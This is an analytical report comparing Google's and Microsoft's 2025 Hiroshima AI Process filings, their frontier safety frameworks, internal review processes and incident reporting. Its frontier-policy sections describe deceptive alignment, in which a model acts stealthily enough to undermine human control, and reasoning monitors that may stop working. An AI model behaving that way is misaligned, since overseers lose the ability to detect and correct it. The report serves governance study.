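# Google's and Microsoft's 2025 reports under the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework

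## What the framework asks and what kind of evidence a filing is

The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, to work on the governance of advanced artificial intelligence. By the end of that year it had agreed a Code of Conduct, a voluntary list of 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Since February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has run the Reporting Framework, a questionnaire on how organisations apply the Code. A filing is one organisation's published answers to that questionnaire. Microsoft and Google both filed in April 2025.

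The 11 actions cover the whole life of an AI system. Developers who follow them identify and reduce risks before release, and deal with vulnerabilities and misuse afterwards. They publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, disclose their governance policies and invest in security. They also develop ways to mark AI-generated content, fund safety research, apply AI to large global problems, support technical standards, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

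The Code included no way to find out who was following it. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, the G7 asked the OECD in 2024, under Italy's presidency, to develop a way to monitor voluntary adoption. The OECD began a pilot in July 2024 and launched the finished questionnaire at the AI Action Summit in France in February 2025.

### The questionnaire

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. The OECD tied each section to particular actions of the Code.

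| Section | Questions | Actions of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 |
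| 6. Research and investment on safety and societal risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

Questions about dangerous model capabilities appear mainly in sections 1 and 2, and those about internal oversight and public reporting in sections 3 and 4. The two questions in section 5 cover the marking of AI-generated content, and question 6.b covers research on such marking.

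Question 1.d, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks, is a yes-or-no question. The OECD left an open text box for every other question, with no minimum length and no list of evidence to attach. Some questions have several parts to answer in a single box. Question 2.g combines five questions on security, including how the organisation protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats.

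The wording of the questions also allows general answers. In question 1.c, the OECD asks how an organisation tests a system before it leaves development, for example through red teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to make the system fail or cause harm. An organisation can answer by describing its red teams in general terms, without naming a model or giving a result. The OECD comes closest to asking for results in question 3.a, but it asks only which kinds of evaluation result appear in the organisation's public documentation. Much of that documentation consists of model cards, which describe a model's intended uses, limits and test results.

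The form doesn't define "advanced AI system", so each organisation chooses what to write about. Google writes mostly about its frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Microsoft writes more broadly about models, cloud services and finished products such as its Copilot assistants.

Before sending its answers, an organisation ticks a box to confirm that they are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD states on its register of filings that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" answers before publication, that each organisation is solely responsible for their accuracy, and that its recognition of participants does not certify compliance with the Code. It also tells organisations to leave out confidential information.

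A filing is therefore good evidence that a company was willing, on a given date and under its own name, to describe its practices in a certain way. Outsiders can compare that description with the company's later conduct. The filing is much weaker evidence that the company follows a practice consistently, and on its own it is almost no evidence of whether the practice works.

### The two filings as documents

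Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025. Google's report of the same title (2025) followed on 18 April, although a PDF copy of the same answers, Google (2025), has 22 April on its cover. Microsoft's filing has 60 pages and Google's has 28, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington. Microsoft's was the longest in the first round, in which filings ran from 9 to 60 pages. Google's was longer than Amazon's, which had 23 pages, but one of Google's pages contains only a section heading.

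In question 4.b, the OECD asks whether relevant staff receive training on the organisation's governance policies and risk management practices and, if so, how. Google answers in 56 words. It says its teams receive training on general and machine-learning-specific safety and security, and on the company's AI principles and practices. It adds that it has internal policies and guidelines, "such as those mentioned in our previous answers". Google does not say how many people take the training, how often, or whether it is compulsory.

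Microsoft answers the same question, which is about staff training, in well over 2,000 words. All employees must take a company-wide ethics course that includes training on responsible AI, and 99 percent had completed it by 22 January 2025. Seven optional learning sessions on responsible AI drew 6,798 attendees during 2024, and a separate event had 1,020 people at its live session. Training takes up only a small part of the answer. The rest covers executive committees, the review of high-risk products, and two long case studies, one on a tool that drafts summaries for radiologists and one on the voice feature of Copilot. This is the filing's fullest account of how Microsoft reviews risky products.

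Microsoft's figures make its answer more informative, but an outsider can't confirm the 99 percent, and completing a general ethics course is a low bar for people who decide whether a model is safe to release. Still, a precise claim can turn out to be false, whereas Google's two sentences would be true of almost any training programme. Microsoft could also be asked for the same figure a year later.

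An organisation can also leave part of a question unanswered. In 2.g the OECD asks how often security measures are reviewed. Microsoft says it reviews its security standards at least once a year. Google refers to "routine security evaluations and audits" without saying how often they take place. In 1.e the OECD asks whether organisations use metrics to evaluate risk and "with what caveats". Microsoft begins by writing that valid methods for evaluating generative AI are only beginning to emerge, that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real-world settings, and that they cover fewer languages than the models do. Google describes its benchmarks and its rewards for outsiders who find security flaws, but gives no caveats. The OECD published both answers as submitted.

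Much of the length of Microsoft's filing seems to come from text written for another document. In answer 6.a, Microsoft refers to "the Measurement section earlier in this report", but neither the questionnaire nor the filing has a section of that name. In 4.g it promises more detail on a fellowship programme "later in this report", and in 4.b it measures staff growth from the publication of "the 2024 transparency report". That was Microsoft's first annual report on responsible AI, and according to answer 3.a, the second was due the following month. Microsoft most likely pasted in text it had drafted for the second report. It also reused text within the filing. Several paragraphs of 6.a recur almost word for word in 6.c, including a sentence that introduces a summary of research "below", but no such summary follows in 6.c.

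Reusing annual report text affects how well the answers fit the OECD's questions. The questions are about standing practice, while an annual report covers what a company did in a year and tends to emphasize achievements. Reuse does not make the statements less true, and text drafted for an annual report may have had more internal scrutiny than answers written for a questionnaire.

Google kept its answers short by referring readers to other documents. Its answer to 3.d, on the sources of its training data, is a single sentence referring to its model cards and technical reports. Its answer to 4.c, on how it tells the public about risk management, is mainly a list of websites and one annual report. Google's PDF copy prints the addresses behind the links, of which there are more than a hundred. Some lead to substantial documents, such as version 2.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's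 policy on severe risks from powerful models. A reader who follows these links can learn more than from many of Microsoft's paragraphs, and can check whether the documents contain what Google says they do. But a filing made of links is not a fixed record, because the OECD stores only the answers and Google can revise or move a linked page at any time.

Both filings contain small errors, as one would expect when nobody edits them. Microsoft states the first point of its opening answer twice in a row. Google calls a certification standard ISO/IEC 42001-2003 in one sentence and, correctly, ISO/IEC 42001:2023 in the next. Google also refers readers several times to its answer to question 1.d for details of an information-sharing agreement among AI developers, but 1.d is a yes-or-no question and the answer is just "yes". Google had to put the details in a comment field at the end of the section.

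### What outside readers made of the first round

*How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD's own analysis from September 2025, drew on 20 filings, which matches the number in the register up to the end of May 2025. The OECD has since described the report as an analysis of all 25 filings of 2025, but five of those came out between October and December, after the report appeared. According to Zawya's news item *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025), the main findings were that leading developers are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many are developing increasingly sophisticated methods to evaluate and reduce risk. The report covered both Google and Microsoft.

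The OECD based these findings on twenty organisations' own answers, so it could establish what developers report and how their reports differ. Those answers are not enough to show that developers have made their systems more secure, because the organisations were describing themselves and had volunteered to do so. Organisations with little to show could choose not to file.

In a January 2026 Brookings study, Bogen and colleagues assessed the framework's value in global AI governance. They found the answers high-level, hard to compare and hard to verify. They also reported uncertainty about the framework's purpose, audience and use. Their recommendations included clarifying its role among other governance instruments.

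The two filings support this criticism. On staff training, one company wrote 56 words and the other a long essay, so readers cannot tell whether the companies differ in their training or only in how much they wrote about it. The filings also show the confusion about audience. A government official might want test results, a business customer might want product documentation, and the general public might want something much shorter. Microsoft raised this issue in answer 3.e of its filing, urging more thought about "what information is needed, for whom, through what mechanism".

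There is still a serious case for the loose format. Brookings itself credits the framework with documented success and wants to build on it. Because the questionnaire is voluntary and open-ended, very different organisations can use it. The first round included seven filers from the United States and nine from Japan, and filers ranged from OpenAI to a preparatory school in Korea. Requiring test results for each model would have made no sense for most of them, and might also have deterred some of the large developers. Open-ended questions also suit a field where good practice is unsettled, because organisations can describe methods that the questionnaire's designers had not thought of.

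Companies also see a benefit in having one set of questions. The OECD blog post *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* presents the view of the software company Salesforce that the framework can reduce fragmentation in AI governance and make openness a commercial asset. Microsoft similarly argues in its filing that the frameworks it reports under overlap heavily on risk assessment, risk mitigation, incident reporting and governance, and that common reporting could streamline expectations across jurisdictions. Both companies have an interest here, since fewer and more uniform reporting duties save them money. The argument holds only if the common report contains what governments and customers would otherwise have asked for separately, and the first round suggests that it often does not.

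### Version 2.0 and the second round

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire, version 2.0, in Paris on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to OECD (2026), the new version distinguishes between organisations that develop models, those that build applications and those that deploy them, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It covers newer technology such as AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and links to an OECD catalogue of tools and metrics. The OECD also simplified the form to make it easier for small and medium-sized firms. IT Brief Australia reported in September 2026 that Microsoft had worked in the informal, OECD-led task force that developed the new version.

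According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, a post of 23 November 2026, the seven themes remain, but several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text. This is the change most relevant to the Brookings criticisms, as readers can count how many organisations report a practice and then read how each one carries it out. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a post of 1 December, gives examples of such counts. Of 31 organisations that filed between June and September 2026, 26 build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and eight describe assessments that cover the whole system around a model, including the tools it can use and the data it can access.

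Counts like these were hard to make from the first round, because someone had to read each essay and decide whether it mentioned the practice. The filings are now easier to compare, but the OECD still publishes both the ticks and the free text without checking them. A tick counts the same whether the company's procedure is thorough or thin. The aims of the revision are also in some tension. A simpler form brings in more small organisations, and the second round did draw a broader group, with French organisations, absent from the register in 2025, making nine of the 31 filings. But a simpler form does little to get more detail from the handful of companies that build frontier models.

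By the end of May 2026, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete the new version, and the OECD lists Microsoft among them. As of 30 November 2026, the OECD's register showed that Microsoft had kept its pledge with a new filing for the third quarter of 2026, published on 2 October. Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI had also pledged but had no 2026 entry by then, though organisations can still file.

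Google has very probably filed again as well. The register contains an American entry for the second quarter of 2026, also published on 2 October, without an organisation's name. The only other entry that gives a country and date but no name is Google's filing of April 2025. This is an inference from the table's layout, which is weaker evidence than Microsoft's named entry.

The OECD invites organisations to update their filings every year. Microsoft published a newer filing almost eighteen months after its April 2025 one, and both companies released several generations of models in between. The April 2025 filings record what each company chose to state that spring. The OECD plans another analytical report, which will cover filings it receives by 15 January 2027.

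## How each company says it handles dangerous model capabilities

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google and Microsoft, agreed to publish policies on the most severe risks from their frontier models. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Google and Microsoft both issued a version in February 2025, two months before filing their Hiroshima reports, and their answers on dangerous capabilities mostly summarize those documents.

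### The two answers

Google bases its policy on Critical Capability Levels, thresholds of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. Google's filing mentions levels for misuse, where people use a model to do harm, and for deceptive alignment, where the model itself might pursue hidden aims while appearing to comply.

Google runs "early warning evaluations" to find out whether a model is nearing a dangerous capability level. Each evaluation has an alert threshold that the model should reach before it reaches the level itself. The gap is a safety buffer for any progress the model might make before Google tests it again. Google tests the model with scaffolding, such as software that lets it use tools, because people will probably build similar systems around it later. If fast progress makes the buffer look too small, Google may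 test more often or move the threshold.

Google says it protects against misuse with security measures, which make it harder to steal the model's weights, and deployment measures, which include training the model to behave safely, filtering requests and responding to abuse. It says it may use automated monitoring to address deceptive alignment.

The filing does not say which kinds of misuse have a Critical Capability Level. It lists some risks that Google tests for: self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself), offensive cybersecurity, child safety harms and persuasion. Of these, only cybersecurity was a misuse domain in the framework at the time. The list omits the other two misuse domains, weapons of mass destruction and the acceleration of AI research.

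Microsoft says it tracks three capabilities: helping someone develop and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons; helping someone carry out highly destructive cyberattacks; and advanced autonomy, which means completing expert-level tasks, including AI research, without human help. It rates each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft may deploy a low- or medium-risk model with appropriate safeguards, but a high- or critical-risk model needs further review and extra safety and security measures before deployment. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it says it "will pause development and deployment" until its safeguards are good enough.

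### What the frameworks add

Neither filing includes the thresholds. The table instead compares the misuse levels in version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) from Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, with the "high" ratings in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025).

| Area | Google: Critical Capability Level | Microsoft: "high" rating |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Gives an actor with few resources a substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties | Meaningfully helps a PhD-level expert with a novel threat, or someone with a general science education with a known one |
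| Cyberattacks | Drastically cuts the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations, or cuts the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold | Meaningfully helps someone of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks, for example by finding new chains of unknown software flaws |
| AI research and autonomy | Substantially speeds up AI progress, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate, or fully automates AI research at a competitive cost | Completes a range of tasks that would take a person several days, or nearly all coding tasks at expert level |

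The companies also measure added risk against different baselines. Google compares the cost of high-impact cyberattacks with what attackers could do using the AI tools of 2024. Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools and information available at the time of assessment, including models whose weights anyone can download. Under Microsoft's approach, a model looks less dangerous once a competitor has released something similar. That is reasonable for a single release decision, since holding the model back might prevent little harm, but it can miss risk that the whole industry adds in small steps.

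Microsoft is much more specific about timing. It first screens models using benchmarks for six general abilities, including scientific reasoning and software engineering. It screens any model that it expects to have frontier capabilities, and any model whose pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The screening takes place during and after pre-training, before deployment, and then at least every six months. If a model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft assesses it more deeply for the three tracked capabilities and repeats that assessment at least every six months.

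Google says only that it intends to test its most powerful models "regularly", but the safety buffer depends on the time between tests. If a model's ability could rise by at most *g* points a month and Google tests every *t* months, the alert must be set at least *g* × *t* points below the Critical Capability Level. The framework doesn't give a value for *g* or *t*.

At Microsoft, the Executive Officers responsible for the AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decisions. At Google, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve the response once a model triggers an alert, and the framework names three internal councils as examples.

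Google also writes in its framework that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The filing's answers on risk management omit this condition. Google argues that some safeguards do little for society if only one company applies them. This is somewhat persuasive for theft of model weights, since a thief could target a less secure developer, but it also gives Google a reason to do less if competitors do less.

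### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model that is far better than its last one at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Under Google's procedure, such a jump in ability is a reason to run the early warning evaluations. Suppose the model then sets off the alert for high-impact attacks. Google has to judge how close the model is to the Critical Capability Level, with help from outside experts "as needed". To reach that level, the model must cut the cost of an attack at least tenfold. If an attack would have cost $2 million with the tools of 2024, the model would have to bring the cost down to $200,000 or less. An estimate of $300,000 would fall short, but different assumptions about one stage of the attack could change the result. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which assesses a later model, describes how Google studied past attacks and asked experts to estimate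 the cost of each step.

If Google decides that the model is well short of the level, it may just add more testing. If the model has reached the level, Google recommends level 2 security on a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which higher levels protect against more capable attackers. It also prepares a safety case, a written argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level. One of Google's governance bodies must find the safety case adequate before general release, which Google defines as public use without significant restrictions. A restricted preview could therefore come earlier.

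Under Microsoft's procedure, the same model might not get past the screening stage. Cybersecurity is not one of the six general abilities, although a big improvement in it would probably show up in software engineering or tool use. Microsoft also defines frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of the six abilities, or better-than-frontier results in most of them, so a model that is a large advance for Microsoft but still trails its competitors might not qualify.

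If the model reaches the deeper assessment, Microsoft tries to bring out its full ability, for example by fine-tuning it or connecting it to tools, and then rates it. A medium-rated model partly automates the planning of simple attacks such as phishing, but not their execution. A high-rated model gives "meaningful uplift" towards highly disruptive attacks. A model that could carry out ordinary attacks by itself fits neither description well, so Microsoft would have to decide how to rate it.

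If a model is rated high, Microsoft adds safeguards and retests it until the rating is medium or low. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can lower its rating, but the model may still have the ability to carry them out, and someone who stole its weights could undo the training. Both frameworks therefore pair such safeguards with security measures.

Some discretion is unavoidable in applying either framework, but it means that two honest teams could reach different decisions about the same model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that cyber thresholds can be hard to set and evaluate. Fixed test scores would be easier to check, but they go out of date quickly.

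### Deceptive alignment, pausing and outside testers

Of the two companies, only Google had a policy on deceptive alignment in April 2025. Version 2.0 of its framework defines two levels. A model reaches the first when it understands its situation and can act stealthily enough that Google cannot rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. Google's remedy is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At the second level, monitoring no longer works, and Google lists only future research as a response.

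None of the capabilities Microsoft tracks covers whether a model would deceive the people overseeing it. One of them, advanced autonomy, measures how much work a model can do alone. Microsoft's framework mentions monitoring a model's written reasoning as a possible safeguard but sets no threshold for using it.

Google and Microsoft are closer on pausing than their filings suggest. Google's answers on risk and governance include no statement about pausing, but its framework says that if available safeguards may not be enough, the response "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". Microsoft's commitment is still firmer, because it says it "will" pause, and the commitment includes development. The difference is smaller for general release, since Google also requires an approved safety case for any model that has reached a misuse level. Each company has an interest in releasing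 its models, and its own employees decide whether the safeguards are sufficient.

Neither company promises outside testing of every frontier model. Microsoft says qualified external experts take part in evaluations of tracked capabilities "as appropriate", but gives no example. Google says outside groups, including a government body, tested its Gemini 1.5 model using methods they designed themselves. Some worked full-time and others one or two days a week, probing the model by hand or building automated tests. This is good evidence that outsiders had real access to one model. But Google does not name the groups or give their findings, so readers cannot tell whether the testers found anything serious or whether Google changed the model as a result.

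### Changes to the frameworks since 2025

Google DeepMind (2025) added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025. This level covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Version 3.1 followed on 17 April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of the research organisation GovAI, that version introduced Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe, and raised the security standard for misuse levels to add protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

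One of the new lower levels covers stealth and situational awareness. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treated very similar abilities as a Critical Capability Level. Version 3.1 puts them in a combined section with AI research, and the remaining Critical Capability Levels in that section concern only AI research. Google may now act on these abilities earlier, but it has also moved them into the category for less serious harm.

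The GovAI reviewer considers version 3.1 an improvement overall, but objects that it leaves too much to Google's judgement. Google says it may involve outside parties "as needed", but not when it would do so or what information they would receive. The framework also does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. These criticisms are fair, and the point about outside parties applies equally to version 2.0. Google thanked GovAI for input on that version, so GovAI is not a complete outsider. In a wider comparison of developers, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Google DeepMind in the top three, with Anthropic and OpenAI.

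Microsoft's February 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* adds two tracked capabilities: harmful manipulation and loss of control, which includes deceptive behaviour. It sets no thresholds for rating a model high or critical on either, and Microsoft says it is still researching how to test for them and what level of risk to accept. The revision also drops the earlier reference to monitoring written reasoning. It leaves the thresholds for the original three capabilities and the promise to pause unchanged.

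Other changes loosened the review schedule. Microsoft now repeats the deeper assessment when a deployed model's risk profile changes materially, instead of at least every six months. It still screens models every six months. It reviews the framework at least once a year, down from twice. In the change log, Microsoft attributes these changes to regulation and emerging industry standards.

Microsoft also now decides which models to screen using the definitions in laws such as the European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, which replaced its own trigger of 10^26 operations. It also screens models it has fine-tuned, including other companies' models, if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Legislation in turn uses companies' frameworks as a point of reference, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*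 (2025).

Microsoft became more specific about outside testing. Internal experts who are independent of the model's developers now decide whether to bring in outsiders, and Microsoft says it will disclose the outsiders' role "where applicable". The outsiders sometimes test the model and sometimes only review Microsoft's own tests.

Both companies had explained their flexible wording before these criticisms appeared. Google called version 2.0 exploratory and said it had chosen its levels conservatively. Microsoft argued that qualitative thresholds suit a field where risk assessment methods are still developing. These reasons justify loose thresholds better than they justify loose rules about who decides, because a company can specify who decides without any advance in testing.

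### Two recent assessments

Google found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is no longer its newest model, had reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the Critical Capability Level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an entry on a website that tracks changes to companies' documents. Google said its safeguards remained in place.

An earlier Google model had already produced the same result, setting off the alert for help with high-impact attacks but reaching neither cyber level. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes the tests. Google measured autonomy with hacking exercises at three levels of difficulty, from undergraduate to professional. To measure how much the model could help an attacker, it used eight challenges covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and operational security, such as avoiding detection.

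The alert worked as intended, going off before Google judged a model to have reached the level. But it has now gone off for at least two models, so it can no longer serve as a first warning. Google's estimate of how far a model is from the level now matters most. The alert may be very cautious, or Google may be overestimating the distance, and outsiders would need the underlying cost estimates to judge.

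The closest comparison from Microsoft is Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026), which covers a small model released on 27 July 2026 to find and fix software flaws. Microsoft gives access only to approved customers of MDASH, its system for scanning code with several models. The card describes tests of cyber ability, automated attacks that drew on more than a million conversations, hands-on work by security experts, and an assessment by an unnamed independent third party. The third party found no problems of critical severity, but Microsoft does not say whether it found less severe ones.

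The model scored zero on all three parts of ExploitGym, a benchmark for writing working attacks. This is reassuring about the released model, but Microsoft tested it after safety training, so the zeros could partly reflect refusals rather than inability. Within the MDASH system, the model helped raise the score on CyberGym, a test of analysing real software flaws, from 88.4 to 95.95 percent.

The card does not mention the Frontier Governance Framework or give a risk rating, even though Microsoft says in the framework that it will publish the risk classification of models it assesses. The model may have been out of scope, because it is a fine-tuned version of a small coding model and the 2026 rules cover only legally defined frontier models and substantial fine-tuning. If so, Microsoft can release a specialised cyber model without rating it under its own policy on cyber risk. This gap could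 matter more as small models improve. In November 2026 Microsoft released a successor, MAI Cyber 2 Flash. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that the successor outperforms OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one cyber benchmark at less than 2 percent of the cost per task.

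## Who oversees AI inside each company, and what each publishes

Most AI products fall well below the capability thresholds in either company's frontier policy, but some can still harm people, such as a tool that drafts medical reports or a chatbot that imitates voices. The OECD therefore also asks who inside a company reviews its AI systems, how the company handles incidents, and what it tells the public.

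### Lines of authority

Under its AI Principles, Google pursues projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. It applies the principles through launch requirements, leadership reviews and further checks after launch. The only body Google names in its answer on governance is Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council. The council reviews early ethics and safety assessments of new model capabilities and gives feedback while a model is in development. It later reviews the results of pre-release safety tests, and its decisions "inform releases".

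That phrase leaves unclear whether the council can stop a release or only advise the people who decide. Google doesn't say who sits on the council, whom it reports to, how many models it has reviewed or how many people support its work.

Microsoft describes a chain of responsibility that starts with a board committee on environmental, social and public policy, which receives regular progress reports and gives guidance. Below it, the Responsible AI Council meets every quarter, led by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott. Corporate vice-presidents sit on this council and answer for how their groups follow the company's AI policies. Each vice-president has a division lead who runs the process, helped by "champions" in the product teams. The Office of Responsible AI advises all of them on legal and regulatory requirements, defines their roles and runs the review of high-risk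 uses.

Microsoft counts over 540 employees in its responsible AI community, more than half of them full-time. The community had grown by 33 percent, or roughly 130 people, since the previous annual report. The total includes researchers, engineers and red teamers, so the number of people who review products is far below 540.

The vice-presidents have the authority to change a product, which is a real advantage. They also have a reason to ship it. Much therefore depends on the Office of Responsible AI, and Microsoft does not explain what happens when a vice-president disagrees with it.

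### The Sensitive Uses review

Microsoft's teams must report an AI system to the Office of Responsible AI if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, as some hiring tools do;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, as a tool that detects health conditions might;
- restrict human rights, for example through camera software that discourages people from assembling in public.

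A team with backgrounds in fields such as engineering, law and social science advises a product's developers and sets requirements for it that are often stricter than the company's general rules. Employees submitted 396 cases in 2024, and 77 percent involved generative AI.

One was Smart Impression, a feature in software for radiologists. After a radiologist records the findings from a scan, the feature drafts the "impression", a summary that guides the patient's later care. The main risk identified in the review was a draft that does not match the radiologist's findings. The product team developed a way to measure different kinds of mismatch, such as an invented finding, a missing finding or a missing location in the body. Practising radiologists helped evaluate each release.

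To meet the reviewers' requirements, the team set the feature to stay off until a radiologist requests a draft. The software identifies the draft as AI-generated, and the radiologist must review and sign it before it can enter a patient's record. The team also added a feedback channel and wrote a document on the feature's limits. Customers receive the document, and prospective customers can request it.

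More than 100 radiologists tried the feature in a private preview that covered 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with minor edits or none.

These figures suggest that radiologists found the tool useful, but don't measure its accuracy. A hurried radiologist might sign a draft that leaves something out, and Microsoft writes that its health reviews often look for ways to reduce overreliance on AI. The rate of mismatched drafts before and after the safeguards would be more informative. The team measured mismatches, but Microsoft gives no rate in the filing.

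The total of 396 cases has a similar weakness because it counts only submissions. Microsoft does not say how many projects its reviewers refused, delayed or substantially changed. Outsiders also cannot tell how many products met a trigger but went unreported. Microsoft is fairly careful with the number, writing that it does not see a rising count as a success in itself.

The count has continued to rise. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) records more than 450 cases in the year to June 2026, over 30 percent of them related to AI agents. Over the same period, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. The report does not give the number of refusals for either process.

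One of the newer cases was Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars in a user's work account. Users must approve any action that sends or changes content, unless their original instructions allowed it. Microsoft writes that Cowork qualified for review because of its agentic capabilities, which are not among the three published triggers. Microsoft seems to apply the review more broadly than its written criteria require. That is probably good for safety, but it makes it harder for outsiders to predict what will be reviewed.

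### Incidents and outside audits

Google describes its incident management and crisis response as "mature" and says it has shared information about incidents through blog posts and a status page for its cloud services, but it gives no figures.

Microsoft describes its incident procedure in more detail than Google does. Staff review each incident afterwards, sort the necessary repairs by severity and present the review to senior security executives. A dedicated team tracks the short- and medium-term repairs until they are complete. When staff confirm a fault in one AI service, they open cases for other services that use similar models.

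Microsoft writes that every "incident-level" event in 2024 involved people trying to bypass security measures or misuse its products, and that none resulted from a malfunction or benign use. It describes one group that collected customer credentials exposed on public websites, used them to get into AI services, altered what the services could do and resold access. Microsoft took the group to court, named four developers of the tools involved and seized a website.

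Outsiders can't assess the general claim, because Microsoft doesn't define "incident-level" or give the number of incidents. A later case in its 2026 report shows why the definition matters. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the customer's main audit log. Microsoft fixed the fault, searched over 90 million security logs and found no evidence of exploitation or harm to customers. Companies might classify such a case differently, either as a malfunction or as a vulnerability that never became an incident.

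The 2026 report also contains figures that the filing lacked. Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, of which more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classed 28 percent of the cases as "not a vulnerability" and 13 percent as "AI-derived harm". These figures cover only reported problems and don't measure how often Microsoft's products harmed people. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) describes a study of 13 model providers, including Google and Microsoft, and notes that the prevalence of harms and serious incidents remains unknown.

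Outside auditors have certified part of the AI governance that each company describes. They used ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. Google's certification covers Google Cloud, the Gemini app and Google Workspace. Microsoft's covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and the company says an independent third party validated how it applies the standard.

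Certification is better evidence than a company's own description, but an auditor can find that a company has a sound procedure for managing risk without testing whether a particular model is safe. The certificates also cover named products, and neither company lists its training of frontier models among them. Both companies helped develop the standard used for certification.

### What each company publishes

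Google has published a report on responsible AI every year since 2019. It also releases model cards and longer technical reports, and refers readers to them for the results of safety evaluations and red teaming.

Microsoft organises its documents by type of product. It publishes model cards, and sometimes technical reports, for models it trains itself, such as its small Phi models. For cloud services it writes Transparency Notes, which follow a fixed template covering capabilities, limitations and intended uses. It had published 40 of these since 2019. Applications such as Copilot come with FAQs, and since May 2024 Microsoft has also published an annual report.

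The annual reports can contain results that the filing does not. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a test of whether Phi-4 Multimodal, a model that accepts speech, would infer sensitive attributes from a person's voice. The model did so in 27 percent of test prompts, most often guessing at personality or place of origin. An instruction not to make such inferences cut the rate to 0.4 percent. Outsiders can use a result like this because it gives the risk, its frequency and the effect of the remedy. The remedy is limited, however, because anyone can download the model and run it without the instruction.

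Many Microsoft products run on OpenAI models. For these products, OpenAI describes the model in a system card, a document much like a model card, and Microsoft documents the cloud service that supplies the model and the application built on it. For example, Microsoft updated the Transparency Note for its Azure OpenAI Service in May 2024, when it added GPT-4o to the service.

Copilot Voice, a spoken version of Copilot, also uses GPT-4o. Microsoft had internal and external red teams test both the model and the finished product. The product team then wrote user documentation and added a mechanism that blocks speech that differs too much from the voices users can choose.

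This division makes sense because OpenAI knows how it trained the model and Microsoft knows how the product uses it. Microsoft commits to publishing model cards for "models that we train and deploy", so customers who want test results for the underlying model depend largely on OpenAI, which has sometimes published late. According to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025), OpenAI issued the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after release.

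### The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

Google says in its filing that it publishes model cards and technical reports "regularly", but it sets no deadline. Shortly before the filing, it had released a major model without a model card.

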